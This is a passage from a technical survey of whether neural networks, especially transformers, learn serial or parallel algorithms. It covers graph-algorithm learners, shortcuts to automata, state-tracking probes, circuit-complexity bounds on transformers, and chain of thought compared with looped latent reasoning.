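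GNARL's scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks simply do better on problems in NC. Shortest paths and minimum spanning trees are both in NC, but GNARL does worse on them than on depth-first search. This evidence is indirect, because the reason for thinking depth-first search is inherently serial applies to the fixed-order version. The scores for Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm are also generous, since those runs stop as soon as they reach a correct solution. But when Schutz and colleagues gave the older network the same advantage, its scores rose by only one to two points.

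#### Where imitation breaks down

Behavioural cloning trains the network only on states that the expert visits. If the network makes one wrong choice, it can enter a state unlike any in its training, where it is likely to make another. Schutz and colleagues report that such runs often fail, and that longer runs have more opportunities for a first mistake. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GNARL's success rates on Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm differ by 35 percentage points, although the expert needs about 450 actions for each.

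They also tested whether Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete design works when there is no exact procedure to copy. The task was minimum vertex cover, which asks for the set of nodes with the lowest total weight that touches every edge. It is NP-hard, so practical methods produce good approximations. GNARL's usual network found covers with about 5% less total weight than those of a standard approximation algorithm. With the discrete processor instead, the covers were consistently much worse than the algorithm's, whether the network learned by imitation or from rewards.

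Schutz and colleagues conclude that discrete processing suits exact algorithms better than approximate optimisation. One plausible reason is that each node receives only one message per head, so it can't add up or average information from all its neighbours in one step, as Rodionov and Prokhorenkova acknowledge. The test also left out Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's module for updating numbers, because GNARL's own code updated them.

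Networks can be trained with rewards instead of an expert, but this was unreliable on the standard algorithms. On breadth-first search, a reward for each correct distance led to perfect success. With a reward only for a complete solution, one of five networks succeeded on every test graph and the other four on none. On Bellman-Ford, no network trained with rewards exceeded 40% in validation. Schutz and colleagues did not try rewards on depth-first search, for which they had no natural measure of partial success.

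Choosing one node at a time also takes many more steps where an algorithm could work in parallel. GNARL took 128 steps for breadth-first search, compared with 3.4 for the standard network, and 475 for Bellman-Ford, compared with 6.4. Schutz and colleagues could have let it update several edges per action, but they decided against this because the code would then carry out more of the algorithm.

### Exact targets without exact states

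*ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) kept a transformer's continuous vectors and added exact states only as training targets. In one task, a program folds a square sheet several times and punches holes in it, and the network must list which of the original cells have holes. In the other, a program shifts the rows and columns of a grid, and the network must find where certain labels end up. Small extra decoders learned to read the exact state of the sheet or grid from the network's vectors after each operation.

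After training on programs of one to four operations, the networks were about 95% to 98% accurate on new programs of the same length. Gokul and Meher then tested them on programs of five to eight operations, with and without the state targets, and with two ways of representing position. Absolute encodings give each position its own code, so longer programs use codes that never appeared in training. Rotary encodings represent the distance between positions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were completely correct.

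| Position encoding | State targets | Folding | Grid shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Absolute | Yes | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Rotary | No | 65.1 | 57.5 |
| Rotary | Yes | 66.7 | 59.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement on longer programs came from rotary encodings, although Gokul and Meher credit the state targets in their abstract. The targets added about two points. Their effect was larger in the widest network, where accuracy on folding rose from 54.6% to 62.8%, with gains for all five random seeds.

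They also argue that the targets have to describe the exact state in its natural layout, because networks with random, shuffled or scrambled targets did much worse. But all of those networks used absolute position encodings. When the position encoding was the same, scrambled targets worked as well as exact ones, so the comparison doesn't support that claim.

None of these networks learned an exact procedure. In a shorter training run, the network with both rotary encodings and state targets was right on 85% of programs with five folds, 63% with six, 22% with seven and 7% with eight. No version did well on larger sheets or grids either. The networks had never trained on the input symbol for the larger size, which may alone explain that failure. On CLRS tasks written as text, every version scored below 1% at 64 nodes.

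The contrast with the discrete networks suggests that exact targets had so little effect because they didn't restrict what the network could compute with. Gokul and Meher's decoders read the state from the vectors, but the network can also use anything else those vectors contain. A discrete network has only the exact states to work from at the next step.

### How much of the difficulty is serial?

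The results on depth-first search suggest that most of the difficulty lies in representation and supervision. Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks averaged 12%, while Hint-ReLIC and the discrete network, both trained on small graphs, reached 100% by following a serial search. Changing the pointers or rounding the states was enough, so gradient descent can learn a serial procedure.

Whether the representation or the step-by-step targets (hints) matter more depends on the task. The network in *Attention at Absolute Zero* used yes-or-no bits and direct comparisons of position, and it learned depth-first search perfectly without hints, so a suitable representation can make hints unnecessary. The insertion-sort network used the same representation in both versions, and adding one target raised its score from 0% to 100%.

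These choices still matter more for serial procedures, because errors have far more chances to accumulate over 192 steps than over three. An approximate rule can be good enough for breadth-first search on dense graphs, but depth-first search needs an almost perfect one. This fits a modest version of the NC-learnability hypothesis, in which networks learn parallel solutions more easily through ordinary training because errors have fewer steps to build up over.

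Better representations and targets have made some networks reliable at depth-first search, but they have not shortened the computation. The discrete network runs for the full length of the reference trajectory, GNARL makes two choices for each node, and the hint-free network needs as many steps as the graph has nodes.

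## What do transformers compute when no steps are imposed?

The graph networks that learned depth-first search perfectly could run for as many steps as the graph required. A transformer cannot do this in a single pass because its number of layers is fixed. At one step per layer, a 12-layer transformer would complete only 12 steps of a hundred-step procedure. Yet small transformers can learn to track a hundred successive changes to a few objects in one pass, by combining the changes with one another instead of applying them in order. It is less clear how far large language models do the same.

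### Eight shuffles in three rounds

Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC and someone makes eight swaps. L swaps the left two cups and R swaps the right two. The swaps are L, R, L, R, R, R, R, L. Following them one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, CBA, CAB, CBA and BCA.

One can also combine the swaps without looking at the cups. L followed by R always moves the first cup to the end, whichever cup that is, so the pair acts as a single shuffle. Combining all eight swaps into one shuffle takes seven combinations. As with adding eight numbers, joining neighbours in pairs reduces the depth from seven to three:

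| Round | Shuffles left to combine |
|---|---|
| Start | L, R, L, R, R, R, R, L |
| 1 | first to end, first to end, no change, last to front |
| 2 | last to front, last to front |
| 3 | first to end |

Moving the first cup to the end turns ABC into BCA, the same answer as before. The order of the swaps matters, unlike the order of numbers in a sum, but the swaps can be grouped in any way because $(ab)c = a(bc)$ for any three shuffles.

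The pairwise method skips most of the intermediate positions that the serial method computes. Round 1 gives the combined effect of the fifth and sixth swaps, but not where any cup is after them.

A transformer is well suited to this method because each position can read from any earlier position, so one layer can carry out one round. It can even compute the order of the cups after every swap. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the shuffle stored at position $t$ after layer $l$, starting with the $t$-th swap itself. Each layer then computes

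$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,l-1},$$

which doubles the stretch of swaps that each position covers, until the stretch reaches back to the start. For eight swaps this takes 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 combinations, so it does more work than the serial method. A hundred swaps need seven layers.

A network with too few layers has to be wider to compensate. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks with a single hidden layer that have to combine several elements at once. By their formula, such a network needs 3,456 hidden units to add eight numbers modulo 6 exactly, and about 1.7 million to add sixteen. They also constructed deeper networks that avoid this growth by combining elements in pairs, but they did not show that training finds them.

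### Shortcuts for finite-state processes

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, extended the idea from shuffles to any process with a finite number of states. In such a process, the next state $q_t$ depends only on the current state and the next input $\sigma_t$:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

For the cups, the state is their order and each input is a swap. The paper defines a *shortcut* as a network that gives the right state for every input sequence of length $T$ and whose depth grows more slowly than $T$. It focuses on shortcuts of moderate width, because a wide enough network could memorise every sequence.

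"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a shortcut with depth proportional to $\log T$ always exists. Each input defines a function from old states to new ones, and a transformer can combine these functions in pairs, just as it combines shuffles. The functions need not be reversible, so the result also covers inputs such as "reset to the start".

Some processes need only a constant number of layers, however long the input. The simplest example is *parity*, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A serial procedure flips a bit at every 1. A transformer's attention mechanism can count all the 1s at once, and the rest of the same layer can convert the count into "odd" or "even".

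Liu and colleagues showed that many other processes break down into counters like this one and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. These processes also have constant-depth shortcuts, although the transformer's width can grow exponentially with the number of states. Shuffles of five objects do not break down this way, and a constant-depth shortcut for them would disprove a widely held conjecture in complexity theory.

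To see whether transformers learn shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained some with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such processes, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every process, including shuffles of five objects, the best network was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. More complex processes needed more layers. Training was unstable, though, and these scores are the best of 20 attempts.

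The networks received the correct state after every input as a target, so this training partly resembles training with hints. But a CLRS hint also fixes the step at which the network has to produce each state. Here each state belongs to a position in the sequence, and the network can compute all the positions together. When Liu and colleagues hid most of these intermediate targets for shuffles of five objects, the transformers often failed to learn, while an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads one input at a time) still did well.

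### Where the shortcuts break

The same transformers did badly on inputs unlike those in training. For parity, Liu and colleagues trained them on sequences in which each input was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a sequence of 100 nearly always had between 35 and 65 ones. Accuracy dropped when test sequences contained many more or fewer ones, as one would expect if the network counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd, because it would not have been trained on a count such as 85. An LSTM, which only has to flip a bit each time it reads a 1, made no errors.

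Transformers also failed on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position codes during training only partly fixed this. Liu and colleagues eliminated the failures by making the transformer work serially, writing out each state and favouring recent text when computing the next state.

Transformers can learn a shortcut badly even when it is exactly correct in principle. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained on shuffles of five objects learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. The parallel method itself can work on much longer sequences. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a network with pairwise combination built into its architecture. After training on sequences of 4 to 18 shuffles, it kept a very low error rate on far longer ones and did much better than a standard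 12-layer transformer. Ordinary transformers seem to have trouble learning one combining rule and reusing it at every layer and length.

### Four ways to track shuffles

High accuracy doesn't show which shortcut a network has learned. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) listed four candidate algorithms and worked out what each would look like inside a network. They then fine-tuned small language models, mainly the 12-layer Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects.

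The researchers used two tests. In *probing*, they trained a simple classifier to predict the current order of the objects from the network's vectors at each layer. In *prefix patching*, they ran the network on two sequences that differed only in their first shuffle. During the second run, they replaced the vectors for the first few positions at one layer with those from the first run. If this restored the first run's answer, those positions still held information that the network needed.

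| Algorithm | Method | Orders readable after layer $l$ | Prefix needed to restore the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Apply one more shuffle per layer | About $l$ | Grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | Combine everything in a fixed number of layers | All, from some fixed layer on | The whole sequence, from that layer on |
| Associative | Combine neighbouring stretches | About $2^l$ | Doubles at each layer |
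| Parity-associative | Find the parity first, then the rest associatively | About $2^l$, but parity much earlier | Doubles if both sequences have the same parity |

The parity of a shuffle is whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Eight swaps make an even shuffle, which rules out three of the six orders of the cups. A network can find the parity by counting the swaps, as in the example with 0s and 1s, and then only has to choose among the other three orders.

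All the successful models matched one of the last two rows. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm or the fully parallel one. For three objects a constant-depth solution exists, so the models did not learn the shallowest method available. Models that looked associative under patching also looked associative under probing. In the parity-associative models, some attention heads in early layers focused on the odd shuffles, as counting them would require. Li and colleagues caution that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a given algorithm.

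Whether a model learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training examples could switch it from one to the other. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than model size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative one if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they had not.

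Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on a different task. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use the parity-associative algorithm. Models that first learned to predict the next item in documents made of shuffles always became associative if some shuffles tended to occur together, but completely random shuffles had no such effect. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the full order right.

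### When there is a layer for every step

These experiments show that training can find shallow solutions. They are weaker evidence on whether training is more likely to find shallow solutions than serial ones, because a network with 12 or 16 layers can't apply 100 shuffles at one per layer. A 12-layer model could have applied the first dozen serially, and Li and colleagues' models don't appear to have done even that. But a method that works for all 100 shuffles has an obvious advantage in training.

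A fairer test gives the network enough layers for either method. One small, informal experiment trained eight-layer transformers to combine six symmetries of a triangle, which combine like shuffles of three cups. The goal was to get the transformers to learn the serial algorithm, which took several attempts.

An earlier task, following a chain of plus and minus signs, failed to test for serial computation because the network could just count the minus signs. The triangle task has no such easy count, but standard transformers still didn't learn the serial algorithm when they trained in the usual way, by predicting every item in the sequence. In one such network, no intermediate result could be read from the vectors with above-chance accuracy, and the answer appeared by the third layer, which is too early for a serial computation.

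This network may have memorised a table of all $6^6 = 46{,}656$ sequences. But it may instead have combined the six elements in pairs, which also takes three rounds, and the method used to read its vectors could have missed partial results stored in another form. The timing rules out the serial algorithm but doesn't establish which shallow algorithm the network used instead.

Three changes made the serial algorithm more likely:

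- penalising errors only on the final answer, which left the network free to use the other positions for intermediate results
- giving longer sequences more weight, in proportion to the square of their length
- using the same weights in every layer, which made the second change unnecessary

With the first two changes, a standard transformer learned a mostly serial procedure. The intermediate results appeared in order at successively deeper layers, although some steps shared a layer. Erasing each result at the layer where the serial algorithm needed it destroyed the network's accuracy, but erasing it afterwards didn't lower accuracy. The network kept the procedure when training went back to predicting every item, so the serial solution is stable once learned, even though ordinary training didn't produce it.

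The outcome still varied with the random seed, and the experiment covers only one task and very small networks. But it is the most direct evidence here of a preference for shallow solutions, because the serial algorithm would also have fit in these networks.

### Finding a path in one pass

Results on graph search are more mixed. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that trained transformers often merge sets of reachable nodes from layer to layer. If one set leads from A to B and another from B to C, merging them covers the route from A to C. Merging the largest available sets would double the distance covered at each layer, and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction that does this. The trained networks often made smaller merges than they could have. They had more layers than they needed, so training did not favour the shallowest solution.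 Similarly, the 2-SAT network in *Attention at Absolute Zero* learned doubling only under a tight limit on its steps.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) found something closer to a serial search. In its graphs, several branches of equal length leave one starting node. The model is given the end of one branch and has to name that branch's first node immediately. It learns only from whether its answer was right. An eight-layer transformer solved this for branches up to three nodes long. When it succeeded, its attention usually concentrated on the path from the end of the branch back to the start, moving along it in order from layer to layer.

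Much larger models did only a little better. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned the task for lengths up to five, and GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could test only by putting examples in the prompt, reached seven. These figures are generous, because a model passes at a given length if it does detectably better than guessing.

The models fail to learn from longer branches even though they are deep enough to handle them. Some models fine-tuned on branches of five nodes could handle six, seven and eight, but models fine-tuned on any of those longer lengths never rose above guessing. Xu and colleagues also point to earlier work in which small transformers reached at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems. If the only training signal is whether the final answer is right, a model gets no credit for completing most of a long search, so it may never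 learn the method. A preference for parallel computation would not explain this failure, because the models also failed to learn doubling, a parallel method that would cover eight steps in three rounds.

### Two problems at once

If language models compute in parallel, they might be able to solve two independent problems in the time they need for one. GPT-3.5 showed no sign of this in tests that required an immediate answer. After fine-tuning, it could apply a given rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 30 up to six times in a row, with accuracy falling as the chain got longer. But when it had to follow two chains and add the results, it failed with two steps in each, even on rearrangements of six numbers. Results were similar for chains of alternating additions and multiplications. The model could do five operations in one chain, or three in one chain and one in another, but it did poorly with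 three in one and two in the other.

This is weak evidence of a general limit. Adding the two results is an extra step that can start only after both chains finish. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also have changed GPT-3.5 too little to bring out an ability it already had. The same model learned to add at least 50 numbers at once, and because addition has an easy shortcut, it may well have computed those sums in parallel.

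Newer models do benefit from more parallel computation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer maths problems immediately, but in some runs put meaningless text such as "1 2 3 …" before the answer or repeated the problem several times. The extra text gives the model more positions at which to compute but no more layers, or width but not depth in the terms of *Ceiling of a Task* (2026). It should therefore help only with work that can run in parallel. The table shows percentage accuracy on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations.

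| Model | Problem only | With filler | Problem repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |

Either method raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. GPT-3.5 did not improve here either, so its failure with two chains may be due more to its age than to a limit of transformers. However, Greenblatt could not tell whether the extra positions help with anything besides arithmetic, and the experiment doesn't test whether a model can run two long chains side by side.

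*Everything Everywhere All at Once* provides other evidence of parallel processing. It reports that language models can perform several distinct tasks, all learned from examples in the prompt, during a single inference call. But these tasks are short, unlike the several long chains that GPT-3.5 failed to follow.

### Keeping track of things in ordinary text

Large language models rarely train on pure shuffles, and ordinary text gives them another way to avoid serial work. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The models then had to list the contents of one box.

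In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word before the answer identified the objects in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% by chance. Probes for the locations of all the objects stayed below 30%, so the model had not kept a running record of every box. It also did not update its record of the one box step by step through its layers, since the box's earlier contents were no easier to read in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant mentions in parallel once the question is clear. They found the same in the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

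This differs from the pairwise method in the shuffle experiments. Tang and colleagues suspect the reason is that the text names each object and box, so the model can look up the relevant sentences instead of computing a state. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) likewise argues that transformers often turn state tracking into retrieval from their context. The lookup is fragile because, when an instruction removes an object, the model tags the object's name as one to suppress without tying the tag to a particular box. Removing a jar from one box could therefore stop the model from listing a jar in another.

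Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for serial computation more broadly. If a model solves problems in stages, it should use later layers for harder problems than for easier ones, because each stage needs the result of the one before. Llama 3.1 70B did not do this for harder maths problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. The second half of its layers mostly refined the prediction of the next word. These measurements average over only 20 problems per difficulty level, and measuring which layers matter overall could miss a short serial computation like the one in Xu and colleagues' path-finding task.

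So large models clearly avoid some serial work, but it isn't clear that the reason is the same as in small ones. Training might favour shallow solutions, it might fail to find deep ones, or ordinary text might seldom require deep ones. Csordás and colleagues found some evidence that training matters. When they trained smaller transformers from scratch on maths problems alone, the later steps of a calculation did use later layers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly didn't produce this pattern.

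## Which problems cannot be solved without many serial steps?

Small transformers can track a hundred shuffles in a few layers because shuffles can be combined in pairs. Many other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. Theorists know fairly precisely how much serial computation a transformer gets from its layers, from the text it writes and from running the same layers repeatedly. They know much less about which problems need many serial steps, because most claims that a problem has no fast parallel solution depend on unproved conjectures.

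### The limits of a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, the class for circuits of constant depth with majority gates. They assumed that the network stores each number with a precision proportional to $\log n$ bits when the input has $n$ tokens (words or parts of words). This is roughly the precision a network needs to represent positions in the input, since twenty bits are enough to number a million positions.

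The bound follows from how parallel the architecture is. In each layer, the network multiplies numbers, adds contributions from all positions and divides by a total. Circuits with majority gates can do all of this in constant depth, even when there are $n$ numbers to add. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole network also has constant depth.

If TC0 is smaller than the class of polynomial-time problems, no such transformer can always tell in one pass whether a set of if-then rules is consistent, or whether a given grammar generates a given sentence. However, these results apply only to exact solutions on inputs above some unknown size, so a particular transformer might handle every rule set anyone gives it.

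Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Under this *parallelism trade-off*, as they call it, the parallelism that makes these networks practical to train at a huge scale also restricts what they can compute. They said the restriction might help learning by ruling out unhelpful functions, an idea similar to the NC-learnability hypothesis, but they had no evidence for this.

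The proof assumes that the network adds up all its numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, but real hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With two significant digits, adding 4 to 100 and then another 4 gives 100, but adding the two 4s first gives 110. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved the TC0 bound with rounding at every addition, but only for numbers with a fixed decimal point, and left open the case of floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision.

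They also proved a tighter bound for networks whose precision stays constant as the input grows. One pass of such a network can compute only functions in *AC0*, which is TC0 without majority gates. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, so these networks cannot find parity by counting the 1s once the string is long enough.

### One gate per token

A chain of thought escapes these limits because every written token adds another pass. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates by writing on the order of $T$ tokens. Their construction works as follows:

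1. The position code at each point in the text specifies the next gate: its type and which two earlier values it takes.
2. Attention looks up those two values, which are either part of the input or already in the text.
3. The rest of the network computes the gate's output and writes it as the next token.

The model needs only one pass to compute each gate, however deep the circuit is, because the gate's inputs are already written down. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can therefore solve every polynomial-time problem. The model needs only constant precision and vectors whose length grows with $\log n$, but the result allows a different network for each input length.

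A very short chain adds no computational power, though. Suppose a model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, before answering. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can test them all in parallel, checking whether each token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows from it. This takes constant depth however many tokens depend on one another. In general, a chain of $\log n$ tokens has only polynomially many possible versions, so it leaves the model in TC0. A chain of a hundred tokens has about $10^{30}$ possible versions, which is too many to test this way.

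Simulating gates is a clumsy way to run an ordinary algorithm. Earlier proofs used Turing machines, which have to move along a tape to reach a stored value, so an algorithm of $t$ steps could need about $t^2$ tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to about $t \log^2(n+t)$, or $t \log(n+t)$ for algorithms without multiplication or division. Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 steps, which means roughly 140,000 tokens instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. A chain that writes out a number at every step can hardly do better with a fixed vocabulary, since longer numbers take more tokens.

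#### Are the extra steps what helps?

Written steps also give a model more training targets, which could explain why they help even if the extra serial computation does not. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on answers alone, on a written chain of steps, or on what they call hints. With hints, the model was trained to predict the intermediate results at positions in the input, but it did not read them back. It therefore got the same information about the steps as with a written chain, without the additional passes through the network.

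The experiments used four tasks. One of them, adding numbers modulo 7, is in TC0. The other three were combining shuffles of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder, and working out the output of a logic circuit. Hints always did better than answers alone, but on these three tasks a written chain did much better than hints, especially in networks with few layers. On shuffles, accuracy without a chain was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five objects.

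This is good evidence that the serial steps themselves matter, but it doesn't show that all three tasks require many of them. Composing shuffles of five objects takes only logarithmic depth, so that task is "inherently serial" only in the weak sense that constant depth is probably not enough.

The repeated squaring task even has a shortcut. Li, Liu and colleagues took remainders modulo a prime $p$ below 1,000, and acknowledge that their version does not meet the exact conditions under which cryptographers believe squaring is serial. By Fermat's little theorem, if $p$ does not divide $r$, then

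$$r^{2^n} \equiv r^{\,2^n \bmod (p-1)} \pmod p.$$

For example, squaring 3 three times modulo 7 gives $3^8 = 6561$, which leaves a remainder of 2. The exponent, $2^3 = 8$, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 6, so $3^2 = 9$ gives the same answer. For 1,000 squarings, this shortcut takes about twenty serial rounds of multiplication. A network that fails at this task without a chain therefore does not necessarily lack the depth for it.

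### Written steps follow the work, loops follow the depth

Models can also add serial steps without a chain of thought. A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers repeatedly on its own output, and other models feed a hidden vector back in place of a written token. Both are forms of *latent reasoning*, in which the repeated computation never becomes text. Latent reasoning can increase a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between two states that people can read.

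Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represented computations as graphs with one node per operation. They proved that a chain of thought can evaluate such a graph with a number of tokens proportional to its size (the total work). Latent reasoning can do it with a number of iterations proportional to the graph's depth, since a single hidden vector can hold the results of many operations at once.

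A balanced tree of two-input operations on 1,024 inputs has 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 operations in ten levels. Writing one result per token takes 1,023 tokens, while a looped transformer can complete one level per loop and finish in ten loops. In a chain of 1,000 operations where each depends on the previous result, the work and the depth are both 1,000, so looping saves no steps.

A problem can have less depth than the graph of a particular algorithm for solving it. Applying a thousand successive swaps one at a time takes a thousand serial steps, but repeatedly combining them in pairs reduces the depth to ten. Parallelism is useless only when no such rearrangement exists.

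#### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume logarithmic precision, a graph of polynomial size and operations that a small network can approximate. They also allow a different model for each input length. The latent model has to be much larger because its number of parameters grows with the size of the graph, whereas the chain-of-thought model's depends only on the most complicated single operation. For the tree of 1,023 operations, the bound on the number of parameters is about a thousand times higher for the latent model.

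Loops can also require more total computation. A looped transformer updates every position in every loop, so ten loops over 1,024 positions make about 10,000 updates. A chain of thought makes about 2,000, including the updates for reading the input. Xu and Sato argue that the time per step is still similar, because generating one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle.

The theorem about written steps shows that 1,023 tokens are enough, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. If each pass could work out three levels of the tree at once, 128 + 16 + 2 + 1 = 147 tokens would be enough. To show that a chain of thought is weaker, Xu and Sato needed an upper limit on what short chains can do. They got it by applying the method of trying all chains at once to each block of $\log n$ tokens.

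Let TC$^k$ be the problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve in depth proportional to $\log^k n$. With polynomial width and logarithmic precision, Xu and Sato proved that

$$\text{Loop}[\log^k n] = \mathsf{TC}^k, \qquad \text{CoT}[\log^k n] \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^{k-1},$$

where the brackets give the number of loops or tokens. Every block of $\log n$ tokens is worth only one constant-depth step, so written reasoning falls behind by a factor of $\log n$. The looped model is strictly more powerful at the same number of steps if TC$^{k-1}$ is smaller than TC$^k$, which nobody has proved in general. The comparison also covers only short computations. With polynomially many steps, a chain of thought can solve every polynomial-time problem too.

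In Xu and Sato's experiments, trained networks behaved much as the theorems predict. On sequences of 64 shuffles of five objects, a looped transformer scored 0.8% with four loops, which is about chance (1 in 120), and 100% with six, the number of rounds that pairwise combination needs. A transformer that wrote out a chain of steps scored 0.8% with 16 tokens and 100% with 32, so it could evidently handle two shuffles per token. When the task was to decide whether one node of a 32-node graph can be reached from another, the looped transformer scored 95.8% with four loops, and the written chain needed more than 32 tokens to do as well. Xu and Sato trained the chain-writing transformers to reproduce the steps of serial algorithms, so these networks were not free to find shorter chains.

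#### Sampling and counting

Written reasoning has an advantage over latent reasoning when a model samples its tokens at random. Some counting problems have good randomised approximations but no known deterministic ones of the same quality. One is counting the ways to satisfy a formula that is true when all the conditions in at least one of several lists hold. A model can write out random trials and average the results, whereas the latent models in Xu and Sato's analysis compute deterministically between output tokens. In their experiment on colouring graphs, the chain of thought produced valid colourings more evenly than the looped model, which kept repeating a smaller set.

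The theorem behind this advantage assumes that randomised approximation is strictly more powerful than deterministic approximation for problems of this kind. This is doubtful because many complexity theorists expect that randomness adds no real power to polynomial-time algorithms. If they are right, the theoretical advantage disappears. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, but this does not settle the polynomial-time case. In any event, the advantage comes from random sampling rather than from text, so a looped model with random numbers among its inputs could run the same trials.

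### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that these limits matter for many practical problems. They hypothesize that progress in reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They count any problem outside NC as inherently serial.

A simple example is a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the automaton Rule 110, a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so the rule has eight cases. Yet predicting a cell's value after many updates is as hard as any polynomial-time problem. If a fast parallel method existed for it, every polynomial-time problem would have one. The same is true of computing the output of a logic circuit.

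Predicting a physical system can be just as hard. Billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can carry out any computation, so there can be no general shortcut for predicting where they end up unless there is one for computation in general. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues apply this argument to video. Predicting the next frame is easy for a model that tracks every object's position and speed. But if the model loses track of an object that has gone out of view, it has to simulate everything that has happened to the object since.

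They also list sequential decision problems and mathematical questions, though the case for mathematics is weaker. They compare school word problems to general arithmetic circuits, which are inherently serial under the usual conjecture. But Xu and Sato point out that evaluating an ordinary arithmetic expression needs only logarithmic depth. A word problem that uses each intermediate result once is such an expression, so a problem with a long solution is not necessarily serial.

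Experiments are consistent with the hypothesis but cannot prove it. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues cite results in which one long chain of reasoning beats a majority vote over several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. In another result they cite, a network with 8 layers of width 256 controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. Depth was the better use of computation in these cases, but a parallel solution might still exist.

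#### Diffusion models

Diffusion models start from noise and refine it over many steps, but Liu, Preechakul and colleagues proved that these steps often don't amount to serial computation. If a diffusion model's network is in TC0 and the model solves a problem with high probability given unlimited steps, the problem is also in TC0.

The proof relies on how fast the refinement converges. After $T$ steps, the error is at most proportional to $d/T$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the output. If $d$ stays fixed as the input grows, a fixed number of steps gets close to the final result. Each step has constant depth, so the total depth of those steps is also constant. In practice, one language model was about as good at predicting text with 32 steps as with 1,024.

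The theorem does not apply if $d$ grows with the input, or if the network is badly trained or has a different training objective. It therefore does not cover a model that drafts a long text over a growing number of rounds. *Ceiling of a Task* notes that such drafts can serve the same purpose as a chain of thought.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also acknowledge wider limits to the hypothesis. It concerns worst cases, so a parallel method might work on most inputs that people care about. An approximate answer may be good enough and much easier to compute in parallel. For problems that can't be solved in polynomial time, the amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than the need to do it serially.

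### What has been proved?

The positive results are theorems showing that a given number of layers, tokens or loops is enough for a given computation. Most of the negative results depend on a conjecture. In the table, *NC1* is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| One pass stays within TC0 | Proved, for logarithmic precision and suitable rounding |
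| $T$ written tokens can simulate $T$ gates | Proved |
| A chain of thought adds power at constant precision | Proved |
| One pass cannot combine arbitrarily many shuffles of five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
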